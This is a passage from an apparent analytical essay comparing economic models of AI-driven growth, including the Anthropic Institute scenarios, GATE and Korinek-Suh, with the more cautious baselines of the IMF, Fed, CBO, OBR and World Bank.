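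Aldasoro and colleagues cite the J-curve as a reason to expect a gradual payoff, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* expects any lasting effect of today's language models to take years to appear in output or productivity data. This delay is a good reason for low forecasts over the next few years, but it doesn't imply that the eventual gain will be small, since a firm preparing for a huge gain and a firm wasting its money on AI would have much the same figures in the first year.

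The main reply to the history is that AI can help with its own adoption, which earlier technologies such as the electric motor couldn't. AI that writes software and drafts procedures can do some of the work of reorganising a business. Barhoumi and colleagues describe a further stage at which AI becomes a "drop-in worker", able to take over a job much as a new employee would. A firm that can use AI in this way has less to redesign. The argument only requires AI to be good at the jobs that adoption involves, not at every job in the economy.

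Human decisions could still slow adoption, though. A hospital might be able to install an AI system in a week and then wait three years for a regulator to approve it, or for its insurer to agree on who pays for mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would hold out for decades against a technology this valuable. They point to Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machine exports. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. But it is harder to keep machines from foreigners than to require a doctor's signature at home, and countries have kept domestic rules like that for a very long time.

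### Automating the last tasks

The bottom row of the table shows no limit on output at any elasticity. If machines can do every task, including making more machines, no human task remains to limit output. This reply depends on strictly full automation. Jones and Tonetti describe what happens if 5 percent of tasks, such as dementia care or teaching kindergarten, stay human permanently. Output rises a lot as AI takes over the other 95 percent, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones had stressed the same condition when they first applied Baumol's argument to AI.

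How soon the limit matters depends on how unevenly machines improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines learn from data, with diminishing returns on each task. Their productivity on newly automated tasks therefore keeps pace with their productivity on old ones, and automation spreads fast enough to overcome Baumol's disease even though tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The model reaches full automation in the long run, so it assumes that machines can eventually learn every task. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

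Slow automation could also prevent explosive growth, even without a permanent bottleneck. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years, which averages about 12 percent a year. That is very fast but well below their 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and the same rise over 35 years would average 30 percent a year.

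Growth would be uneven, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers are free to move, automating the first tenth of the economy raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent quadruples it. An economy could therefore grow modestly for a long time before it nears full automation.

Some tasks may stay with humans because customers prefer it. Computers play better chess than any grandmaster, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. Even with a quarter of tasks reserved for people and σ at one third, which they consider pessimistic, they calculate that output would rise eightfold. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on full automation, but the rise would have to happen in under eight years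 for growth to reach 30 percent a year. They concede that, under similar assumptions, AI might not produce explosive growth if it proves so unreliable that people have to supervise a quarter of all work.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Taking all nine together, they put the odds of explosive growth at about even if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider anything under 20 percent unreasonably low. These are judgements rather than calculations, and the objections aren't independent, because a low elasticity would strengthen several of them at once. The odds also cover the whole century, so a forecaster who expects such AI to be decades away could accept them and still predict that AI will add half a point a year to growth over the next ten years.

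## Models that do produce very fast growth, and what they assume

Some economic models include bottlenecks and still produce growth of 15 percent a year or more. In these models, scarce tasks hold back the rest and new capital takes time to build. The model that reaches 15 percent is the most useful for comparison, because the same equations also produce an estimate close to the official forecasts.

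### The Anthropic Institute model

The paper by Korinek and colleagues is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. The company gains if people believe that AI will be powerful, and one of the model's inputs comes from its own data on how people use Claude. But the paper includes every equation, and readers who distrust the company can enter their own assumptions on Anthropic's interactive web page, *What will our economic future look like?*

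The production part divides work into tasks, and each task into single performances, such as one contract review. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. It either helps a worker do the job faster or does the job alone. For small changes, the gain follows the familiar task-based formula:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks AI affects × how often people use it on them × gain each time

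Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain is in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues use an exact solution for large changes and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, as Acemoglu does. When AI replaces a worker, the worker's pay goes to whoever owns the machine, and firms want more machines. The capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent that capital earns.

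The innovation part of the model is a weak idea production function. AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so it speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. AI progress is an input to the model, so a reader who expects AI to improve itself has to enter larger gains by hand. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

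In the unemployment part, displaced cognitive workers look for other jobs but struggle to change occupation. Their wages fall by only half the gap to the market-clearing level each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime. This slows growth because people without jobs produce nothing.

### From half a point to 15 percent

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it a tenth of the time on those, so they do about 1.4 percent of all work with AI. The scenarios then diverge:

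| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people use it on them | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
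| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation (normally 0.17) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of unfilled need that growing occupations advertise each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
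| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3 percent | +13.8 percent | +56.3 percent |
| Labour's share of income (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment (3.8 percent without AI) | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Korinek and colleagues compare the modest scenario to the OECD's estimates and the substantial one to Goldman's 1.5 points. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

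The GDP gain is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although none of the formula's three AI inputs is more than three times as large. The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many tasks, three times the use and 2.7 times the (logarithmic) gain, and these factors multiply to about 20.

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by only 13.4 percent in total, but GDP growth can reach 15 percent in a single year for two reasons. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve that is steep by the end of the decade, so TFP rises 7.3 percent in the last year. Firms also install a great deal of capital. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, GDP rises by 40 percent, or about 10 percent a year on average.

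The model doesn't show whether growth would stay that high. AI would already be doing almost half of cognitive work, so its share could only about double before no cognitive tasks were left. The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

The extreme scenario also requires the share of work done with AI to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economist Ben Moll and a co-author doubt growth will reach such levels. Moll's earlier work on wealth is the basis for how the model supplies capital.

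The public's expectations imply growth somewhere in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. This is poor evidence about AI, since about 30 percent of respondents expected it to save no time even on tasks that suit it. But it shows that the model doesn't need unusual assumptions to produce growth above the official estimates.

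### How much depends on capital and wages

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily investors supply capital and how quickly wages adjust.

| Extreme scenario in 2030, compared with no AI | GDP | Average wage | Cognitive wage | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | +32 percent | +10 percent | −12 percent | 18 percent |
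| Capital responds a third as strongly | +21 percent | −9 percent | – | – |
| Unlimited capital at today's return | +43 percent | +30 percent | – | – |
| Wages adjust at once | +37 percent | +2 percent | −42 percent | 3 percent |
| Wages adjust very slowly | +29 percent | +12 percent | +3 percent | 24 percent |

Wage adjustment mostly determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or lose their jobs. Capital matters more for growth, and the main version of the model makes a generous assumption about it. Capital in the model normally equals 3.5 years' worth of GDP, so a 56 percent larger stock adds nearly two years' worth. Investors would have to provide more than half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment.

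The model has no savers who decide whether to do this, though some of the money could come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a stronger capital response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They did so because most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which is financed and built on a world market within a year or two. Because power lines and data centres take so long to build, the version with scarcer capital is more plausible. If growth in that version shrinks in proportion to the GDP gain, it would still be about 11 percent in the final year.

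### Machines that build machines

Full automation removes a limit that the Anthropic Institute model keeps. Today, doubling the number of machines but not workers produces much less than twice the output. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, doubling their number would double output, and the economy could grow as fast as the number of machines.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy on its way to that point. Tasks differ in how much computing they require, and the hardest task that machines can do gets harder every year, much as computing power has grown. If human work has no upper limit of difficulty, and machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. If there is an upper limit, machines eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh assume that this takes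 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In both cases the formula for long-run growth is the same:

growth = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18 percent a year

The model assumes that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, people discount the future by 4 percent a year, and a tenth of capital wears out each year. A parameter set to 2 measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

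The same numbers imply that people save and reinvest 56 percent of everything the economy produces. If they saved only a quarter, growth would be 2.5 percent a year (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10), even with every task automated. To reach 10 percent, they would have to save 40 percent. Saving might well rise under full automation, because nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that these owners save more of their income than wage earners do.

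Natural resources are another obstacle. Korinek and Suh extend their model to include land and minerals in fixed supply. When these account for a tenth of income and technology does not otherwise improve, growth eventually stops.

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey considers the more realistic case in which technology keeps improving. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to things the economy can't build more of. Today that is mainly labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so technology growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines could do all the work, only land and other natural resources would be left, and they receive less than 5 percent of income. With a share of 5 percent and the same 1 percent technology growth, output would grow by 20 percent a year.

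That number also depends on the share of income that resources earn. If the share were 10 percent, growth would be 10 percent, and the share could rise as everything else became cheap. Trammell and Korinek accept that a resource with no good substitute would eventually halt growth, but like Erdil and Besiroglu they think this is far off. They give no peak growth rate. In their simplest case, with no resource limit and machines that keep improving, growth keeps accelerating.

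Their survey also includes an argument that doesn't depend on rapid progress in AI. Suppose a robot that can do all human work is possible but costs far more than a worker. If wages keep rising and the robot's price doesn't, the robot eventually becomes cheaper. Very fast growth is then likely at some point, but that could be a long way off.

The main objection to these models is that explosive growth hasn't started. Trammell and Korinek concede that growth isn't rising and that computers' share of capital isn't growing rapidly. Their work is still well within mainstream economics. The *Annual Review of Economics* published their survey in 2026.

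### Investment in anticipation of automation

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI released a model of the world economy called GATE. Cunningham lists its forecast as plus 30 percent, and a European Central Bank estimate from the same month as plus 0.29 percent.

Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) describes a loop. Spending on chips and AI research provides more computing power, which lets AI do more tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers". The extra output then pays for more chips. In the model, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but that it passes 30 percent a year only once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE produces this growth even though it includes weak links, with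 an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

The growth comes from investment by a planner who knows what AI will be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a technology that could do all their jobs would justify enormous spending in advance. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output and roughly a hundred times actual spending.

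By default the model also gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which drew disbelief on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. They added investor uncertainty, AI companies that capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers who never find another job. Growth was still 12 percent by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

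*On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE leaves out frictions such as regulation, law and social resistance. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work, so AI in the model can lay bricks as soon as it has enough computing power. But the model also leaves out progress in every technology other than AI, and including it would make growth faster. Golub's review for Epoch AI praises how realistically the model handles hardware and software improvements.

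The planner's investment is a bigger problem than any of these omissions, because it drives the growth and real investors spent far less. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. That may be true, but a model whose first-year spending is off by a factor of a hundred is a poor guide to growth in the third year. GATE is better evidence that very fast growth is possible despite weak links than of when it would happen.

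### The inputs side by side

These models use ordinary growth economics, and their results range from under half a percentage point to more than 30 percent a year, depending on the inputs. The table uses the modest scenario to represent a typical institutional estimate.

| | Typical institutional estimate (modest scenario) | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Korinek and Suh | *GATE* | Trammell and Korinek |
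|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 2 percent by 2030, and 2 percent more with AI's help | 27 percent by 2030, and 3 percent more with AI's help | All, within 5 or 20 years | Rises to all; 30 percent is enough for 20 percent growth | All, with no date |
| Pace of capability gains | AI reaches a few more tasks; gain per use stays at its 2026 level | AI reaches half of all tasks; gain per use doubles by 2030 | Hardest task machines can do rises exponentially | Depends on spending on chips and AI research | Not specified |
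| Research feedback | Almost none | Almost none | None in the main scenarios | AI software and chips only | Not needed, but speeds growth up |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.6 | Below one until machines can do everything |
| Investment response | Capital stock 2 percent larger by 2030 | Capital stock 56 percent larger by 2030 | 56 percent of output saved | A quarter of world output goes to AI at the start | Enough saving to keep building machines |
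| Fastest growth | 2.4 percent | 15.4 percent | 18 percent | Over 30 percent | 20 percent if resources earn 5 percent of income |

The elasticity barely differs between the columns, so it can't explain the gap, and automated research explains little of it. Shenk traces the disagreement among forecasters to which tasks AI can do, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it automates innovation. The first two matter a great deal for the growth rates in the table, but automated innovation matters much less than investment. Korinek and Suh automate research in an extension of their model, and Trammell and Korinek do so in several of their cases. If the feedback from automated research is strong enough, growth keeps accelerating beyond the rates in the table.

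Many economists also seem to disagree with the models about adoption and investment. Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine a 2030 in which robots could do household tasks in any home faster and more reliably than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance of being the closest to reality, and their median forecast for growth in such a world was only about 3.5 percent a year. Any of these models would give much faster growth if capable AI were adopted rapidly and investors supplied the capital, so an economist who expects 3.5 percent has to believe that adoption or investment would lag far behind what the machines could do.

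## How an official baseline is built and how AI enters it

Forecasters build an official baseline by joining the latest economic data to a trend estimated from the past. AI affects the result if it already shows up in the data or if someone adds it by hand. The models that reach 15 percent growth start instead from an assumption about what AI will be able to do.

### From recent data to a published number

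Forecasts for the next few quarters rely mostly on recent figures for output, jobs, prices and orders. These figures show AI-related spending on chips and data centres much more clearly than AI's effect on productivity. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect the effect of AI adoption, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026).

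Further ahead, the usual practice is to let growth return to potential growth. If capital grows in step with output, this is roughly

potential growth = growth in hours worked + TFP growth ÷ (1−α)

where α is capital's share of income, about a third. Suppose hours grow by 0.4 percent a year and TFP by 0.9 percent. Potential growth is then 1.75 percent. A forecaster who wanted 10 percent would have to enter TFP growth of 6.4 percent. Nothing in the equation forbids that, but forecasters generally take the TFP figure from past data, and no rich country's past contains anything like it.

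Trends estimated this way respond slowly. If productivity has grown by 1.5 percent a year for a decade and then jumps to 3 percent, a ten-year average rises to only 1.65 percent after one year and 2.25 percent after five. Forecasters have better methods than a simple average, but they still have to decide whether one good year is a new trend or noise, and it is usually noise. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (April 2026) projected that strong American productivity growth would "gradually fade and converge to historical norms".

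Potential growth has also been slowing. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* (2026), the World Bank estimates that the world's potential growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and expects about 2.2 percent this decade if recent trends persist. An extra half point from AI would not quite make up for the latest drop of 0.6 points.

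The IMF generally assumes that governments will keep their current policies. In April it treated US tariffs as permanent even where the US government had described them as temporary. On the same basis, it projected that US public debt would rise from 124 percent of GDP in 2025 to 142 percent in 2031. This shows where current policy leads and is not quite a prediction, since Congress may well act before then. For AI, the assumption means that the forecast leaves out any new laws that would speed up power plant construction or restrict AI.

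The IMF builds its world forecast from the bottom up. A small team of economists, known as a country desk, forecasts each economy, and the research department supplies common assumptions, such as the oil price, and checks that the results fit together. The IMF's April scenarios of a longer war in the Middle East came instead from a model of the whole world economy, where changing one assumption can speed up technological progress everywhere. In a bottom-up forecast, either the research department has to give every desk the same assumption about AI, or nearly 200 desks have to raise their forecasts separately.

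Finally, the forecast goes through review. The IMF's Executive Board, whose members represent the governments that own the Fund, discussed the October outlook on 28 September, about two weeks before publication. The directors comment on the outlook, but the views in it remain the staff's, according to the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The IMF publishes full editions in April and October. The January and July updates are shorter and cover fewer countries, as an official explained at the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026).

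### How far ahead the forecasts look

Two institutions can hold the same view of AI and publish different numbers because their forecasts end in different years. In 2023 Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034. If the boost rises evenly between those dates, a central bank forecast ending in 2028 would include at most 0.14 points, an IMF forecast ending in 2031 would include 0.27, and a budget office's ten-year forecast would include the full 0.4.

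Over the two or three years that matter most to a central bank, AI may be more of an inflation problem than a source of growth. Data centres compete with other projects for builders, land, electricity and skilled workers well before AI makes the economy much more productive. *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报, attributes this point to the October outlook, along with a warning that central banks may have to tighten policy further if price pressures continue. Higher interest rates would then slow the rest of the economy.

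The IMF's five-year horizon is long enough to include some of the dramatic scenarios. Korinek and colleagues' most extreme path reaches 15 percent growth in 2030, a year before the IMF's April projections end. But the April *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2026) has world growth settling at about 3.2 percent in the medium term, below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7 percent. The horizon therefore doesn't explain why a path like Korinek's is missing. It would explain the absence of a take-off in 2035, since forecasters who expected one and forecasters who thought it impossible could publish identical numbers up to 2031.

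Budget offices publish the longest forecasts, up to thirty years at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and about fifty at Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Most predictions of when transformative AI will arrive fall well within those periods. But this year's data are almost no help in predicting 2050, so a thirty-year projection depends almost entirely on the assumed trend, which is based on how the economy grew before AI. The forecast relies on that trend most heavily in the later years, when AI has had the most time to change the economy.

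### AI in the IMF's outlooks of 2026

The IMF published four sets of projections in 2026. The table gives growth in percent a year.

| Outlook | World, 2026 | World, 2027 | United States, 2026 | United States, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| April | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| July | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| October | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

AI helped raise these numbers mainly through investment and trade. The January forecast reflected stronger investment in technology and AI, especially in North America, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the October upgrade was largely due to continued strong investment in AI infrastructure. This investment helped the countries building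 AI systems, and especially those selling them hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia.

Spending on AI equipment adds to GDP in the country that makes the equipment. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported chips and servers, American GDP rises by only $30 million. The other $70 million adds to GDP in the exporting countries. The IMF found in April that American technology spending had stayed strong at the end of 2025 but that imports had offset its effect on GDP.

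The effect could be large for exporters. In early 2026 the South Korean economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, mainly because of semiconductors and other AI hardware. The IMF had forecast 1.8 percent in April. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) reports that growth beat the forecast by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware and fell short by 0.3 points in the rest of the world. These figures are annualized rates for a single quarter. For the full year, the IMF's July forecast for Korea was 2.6 percent.

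Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $300 billion on AI one year and $500 billion the next, the extra $200 billion adds to growth in the second year. If they spend $500 billion again in the third year, GDP stays higher but the spending adds nothing more to growth. The IMF assumed in July that the AI-driven technology cycle would moderate and made a similar assumption in October, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A baseline that treats AI mainly as an investment boom that cools leaves little room for AI to speed up growth later.

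Productivity gains would last longer, but the IMF mostly treated them as a possibility outside its central forecast. In January, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) said AI "could start to deliver on its productivity promises", which would raise output above the baseline. The summary of its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) again listed faster productivity gains from AI among the things that could lift activity above the forecast.

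The July update is the most explicit. Among its assumptions, the IMF states that "there is no exogenous boost to productivity growth". An "exogenous" boost is one added as a separate assumption, so the IMF's economists did not raise productivity growth on the grounds that AI would improve or spread. They did list "productivity strength" among the things supporting American growth, so the forecast already includes any part of that strength that comes from AI, but it leaves out a further acceleration.

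In October the IMF was less definite. According to 中国证券报, it considered the timing and size of AI's effect on supply unclear and noted that large gains on particular tasks had shown up only weakly in economy-wide data. In one of the what-if scenarios it published with the forecast, productivity gains are larger and arrive earlier than in the baseline. This wording suggests that the baseline includes some gain from AI, though evidently not enough to move world growth far from its usual range.

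In both January and October, the IMF expected the world economy to grow by a total of 6.6 percent over 2026 and 2027. Between those forecasts, the war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimated that the closure reduced world growth in 2026 by a net 0.3 percentage points or so, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). AI investment helped offset this loss. A boom in AI spending and an oil shock can largely cancel each other out in a forecast like this because each changes growth by tenths of a percentage point.

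### Trend productivity at the Fed, the CBO and the OBR

The US Federal Reserve's published projections include no official estimate of AI's effect. Four times a year, each of its up to 19 policymakers submits forecasts for the next few years and for the "longer run", which for growth means the rate it would settle at if nothing else disturbed the economy. The Fed publishes the median. For longer-run growth, it was 1.8 percent in December 2025, the same as in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Some policymakers may have raised their estimates because of AI and lowered them for other reasons, such as slower workforce growth, but the published median doesn't separate the two.

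The CBO includes a separate term for AI. In its February 2026 outlook, it estimated that generative AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade, making the output of American businesses outside farming about 1 percent larger in 2036. The OBR expected AI to add about 0.2 points to annual productivity growth by the end of the five-year forecast it published in November 2025. In the same forecast, it lowered its estimate of British medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 percent to 1.0 percent. It had been too optimistic about productivity for most of the time since the financial crisis, and that influenced the forecast far more than AI did.

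Both AI terms are below the middle of the published estimates. The World Bank's middle estimate was 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, six times the CBO's figure. Slow adoption may explain part of the difference, since some studies start counting a full decade of gains only once AI is in wide use.

Adding a separate term for AI is more transparent than including AI in the trend, because readers can see the number and replace it. Forecasters also don't have to wait for AI's effects to appear in a ten-year average. But like the task-based formula, this approach treats AI as a small addition to an economy that otherwise works as before.

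### The most likely path and the average

A central forecast can mean several things. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that growth will be 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that AI will raise it to 15 percent. The most likely outcome, or mode, is 2 percent. The average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the mean:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 percent

The median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, is normally close to the middle of the range. In this example it is also 2 percent.

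The gap widens over a decade because growth compounds. Output grows to 1.22 times its current level on the slow path and 4.05 times on the fast one. The most likely result is 1.22, but the probability-weighted average is 1.50, which an economy would reach by growing at 4.1 percent a year.

The institutions describe their central figures differently:

| Institution | Main horizon | Separate boost from AI | What the central figure represents |
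|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | About three years, plus the longer run | None published | Each policymaker's most likely outcome; the Fed then reports the median |
| IMF | About five years | None in July 2026 | Baseline on stated assumptions, traditionally treated as the most likely outcome |
| CBO | Ten years, with projections to thirty | About 0.1 points of TFP growth a year | Middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law |
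| OBR | Five years, with projections to about fifty | About 0.2 points of productivity growth by the end of five years | Median |

None of them describes its central figure simply as the mean. The CBO's "middle" could be a median or an average. If it is an average, a gain of 0.1 points a year allows for almost no chance of very fast growth, since even a 1 percent chance of growing by 15 percent instead of 2 would raise the average by 0.13 points.

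The IMF's discussion of risks also indicates that its baseline is not an average. In July it judged the risks to be "tilted to the downside", meaning it thought bad surprises were more likely or larger than good ones. An average over all the possibilities would already have included those bad surprises.

Sometimes the central forecast isn't the most likely outcome. The IMF's April forecast of 3.1 percent growth was based on the war being short and on oil prices from 10 March. In the foreword, the IMF (2026) also gave an adverse scenario with 2.5 percent growth, which it said broadly matched market conditions at the end of March. By the time the report came out in mid-April, markets had moved towards that scenario. For this reason, the IMF called its central number a "reference forecast" instead of a baseline, and it went back to a traditional baseline in July, according to The News' *IMF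 edges 2026 global growth forecast lower to 3pc*.

Forecasters have good reasons to publish the most likely path. In the example, growth is either 2 or 15 percent, so a central bank that set interest rates for the average of 3.3 percent would be wrong in both cases. The average also depends heavily on the probability of 15 percent growth, which nobody can measure well. If that probability is 1 percent, the average is 2.13 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the average is 4.6 percent, so forecasters would spend much of their time arguing about it.

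The mean is more useful for some decisions, such as estimating what a pension fund's investments will be worth on average, and institutions could publish it as well. The Bank of England has published the mode, median and mean of its projections together. Without the mean or the underlying probabilities, readers can't tell how likely a forecaster thinks very fast growth is. In the two-outcome example, the most likely figure is 2 percent whether the chance of 15 percent growth is zero or 40 percent.

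## Why upside scenarios stop at growth rates seen before

A forecast of only the most likely path reasonably leaves out a small chance of very fast growth. Institutions publish scenarios to show the outcomes that a baseline omits, but even their most favourable scenarios for AI don't include very fast growth. In the highest, the world economy grows by about 4 percent a year, which is slower than it grew between 1950 and 1973.

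### The World Bank's strongest decade

That scenario comes from the World Bank's exercise of June 2026. Kose and Stamm start from a baseline with global TFP growth of about 0.8 percent a year through the 2020s and 2030s, down from 1.4 percent in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Their three scenarios with faster growth each run from 2026 to 2039. Each extra percentage point of TFP growth adds one percentage point to output growth. The last two columns of the table apply this rule, assuming potential growth would otherwise stay at the 2.2 percent a year that the World Bank expects for this decade.

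| Scenario | Where the number comes from | TFP growth a year | Output growth a year | Output in 2039, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slowdown since the 2000s | 0.8 percent | 2.2 percent | – |
| First | Middle of the published estimates | 1.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 9 percent higher |
| Second | Optimistic published estimates | 1.8 percent | 3.2 percent | 15 percent higher |
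| Transformative | Strongest decade on record | 2.7 percent | 4.1 percent | 29 percent higher |

In the transformative scenario, the 2030s would be the best decade for world growth since the 1970s. Kose and Stamm set the scenario's productivity growth equal to the "historically strongest 10-year productivity growth rate observed across economies", so it can't exceed that record. The number also doesn't depend on what AI can do. If Kose and Stamm had expected AI to take over every job in the world by 2035, their rule would still have given 2.7 percent. Somebody applying the same rule in 1820 would probably have ruled out the much faster growth of the following century.

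To get world growth of 10 percent a year from the World Bank's equation, Kose and Stamm would only have had to enter TFP growth of 8.6 percent instead of 2.7, because their framework leaves out investment, adoption and the labour market. The result would only restate the TFP assumption, as their published result also does.

A better defence of the 2.7 percent figure is that the World Bank can point to a past decade if a finance ministry asks where the number came from. But by June 2026, published models also included faster growth, such as Korinek and Suh's path to 18 percent a year, so the Bank could have cited a source for a larger number too, though a more speculative one.

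Kose and Stamm call their scenarios "illustrative upper-bound exercises" because they gave poor countries the same productivity gains as rich ones, which is generous to countries with few data centres and patchy internet access. That is a good reason to think their world total is too high for a given gain in rich countries, but it puts no upper limit on the gain in rich countries.

### The IMF's boom, bottleneck and bust

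The IMF's upside cases are smaller. In its January update, the IMF estimated that rapid adoption of AI could raise world growth in 2026 by as much as 0.3 percentage points. Over the medium term, the gain would be 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, depending on the speed of adoption and countries' readiness for AI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Even the top of that range would raise world growth only from a little over 3 percent to about 4. The IMF also cited an earlier scenario in which AI shares fell moderately and borrowing became harder, which lowered growth in 2026 by 0.4 points.

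In April the IMF modelled an AI success and an AI failure, but it combined the success with other, unfavourable changes. American companies found AI more productive than expected, and their investment rose to 5 percent above the forecast by 2030. But China also subsidised its exporters, European productivity fell short of expectations, and all three regions raised tariffs on one another's goods by 20 percentage points. Together these changes had no net effect on world output over the forecast period. The scenario that did raise output relied on economic reforms and lower tariffs.

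The October outlook contained three scenarios specifically about AI. 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan, gives their sizes:

- In the boom, AI spreads faster and raises the level of world TFP by 0.8 percent over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five. World GDP is 0.6 percent higher than in the baseline by 2029 and nearly 1 percent higher in the long run. Inflation stays mild because supply keeps up with demand.
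- In the bottleneck, companies spend as much as planned, but Asian hardware makers can't keep up. Equipment prices jump and the productivity gains arrive late. World GDP is 0.2 percent higher by 2029, US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points more than it otherwise would.
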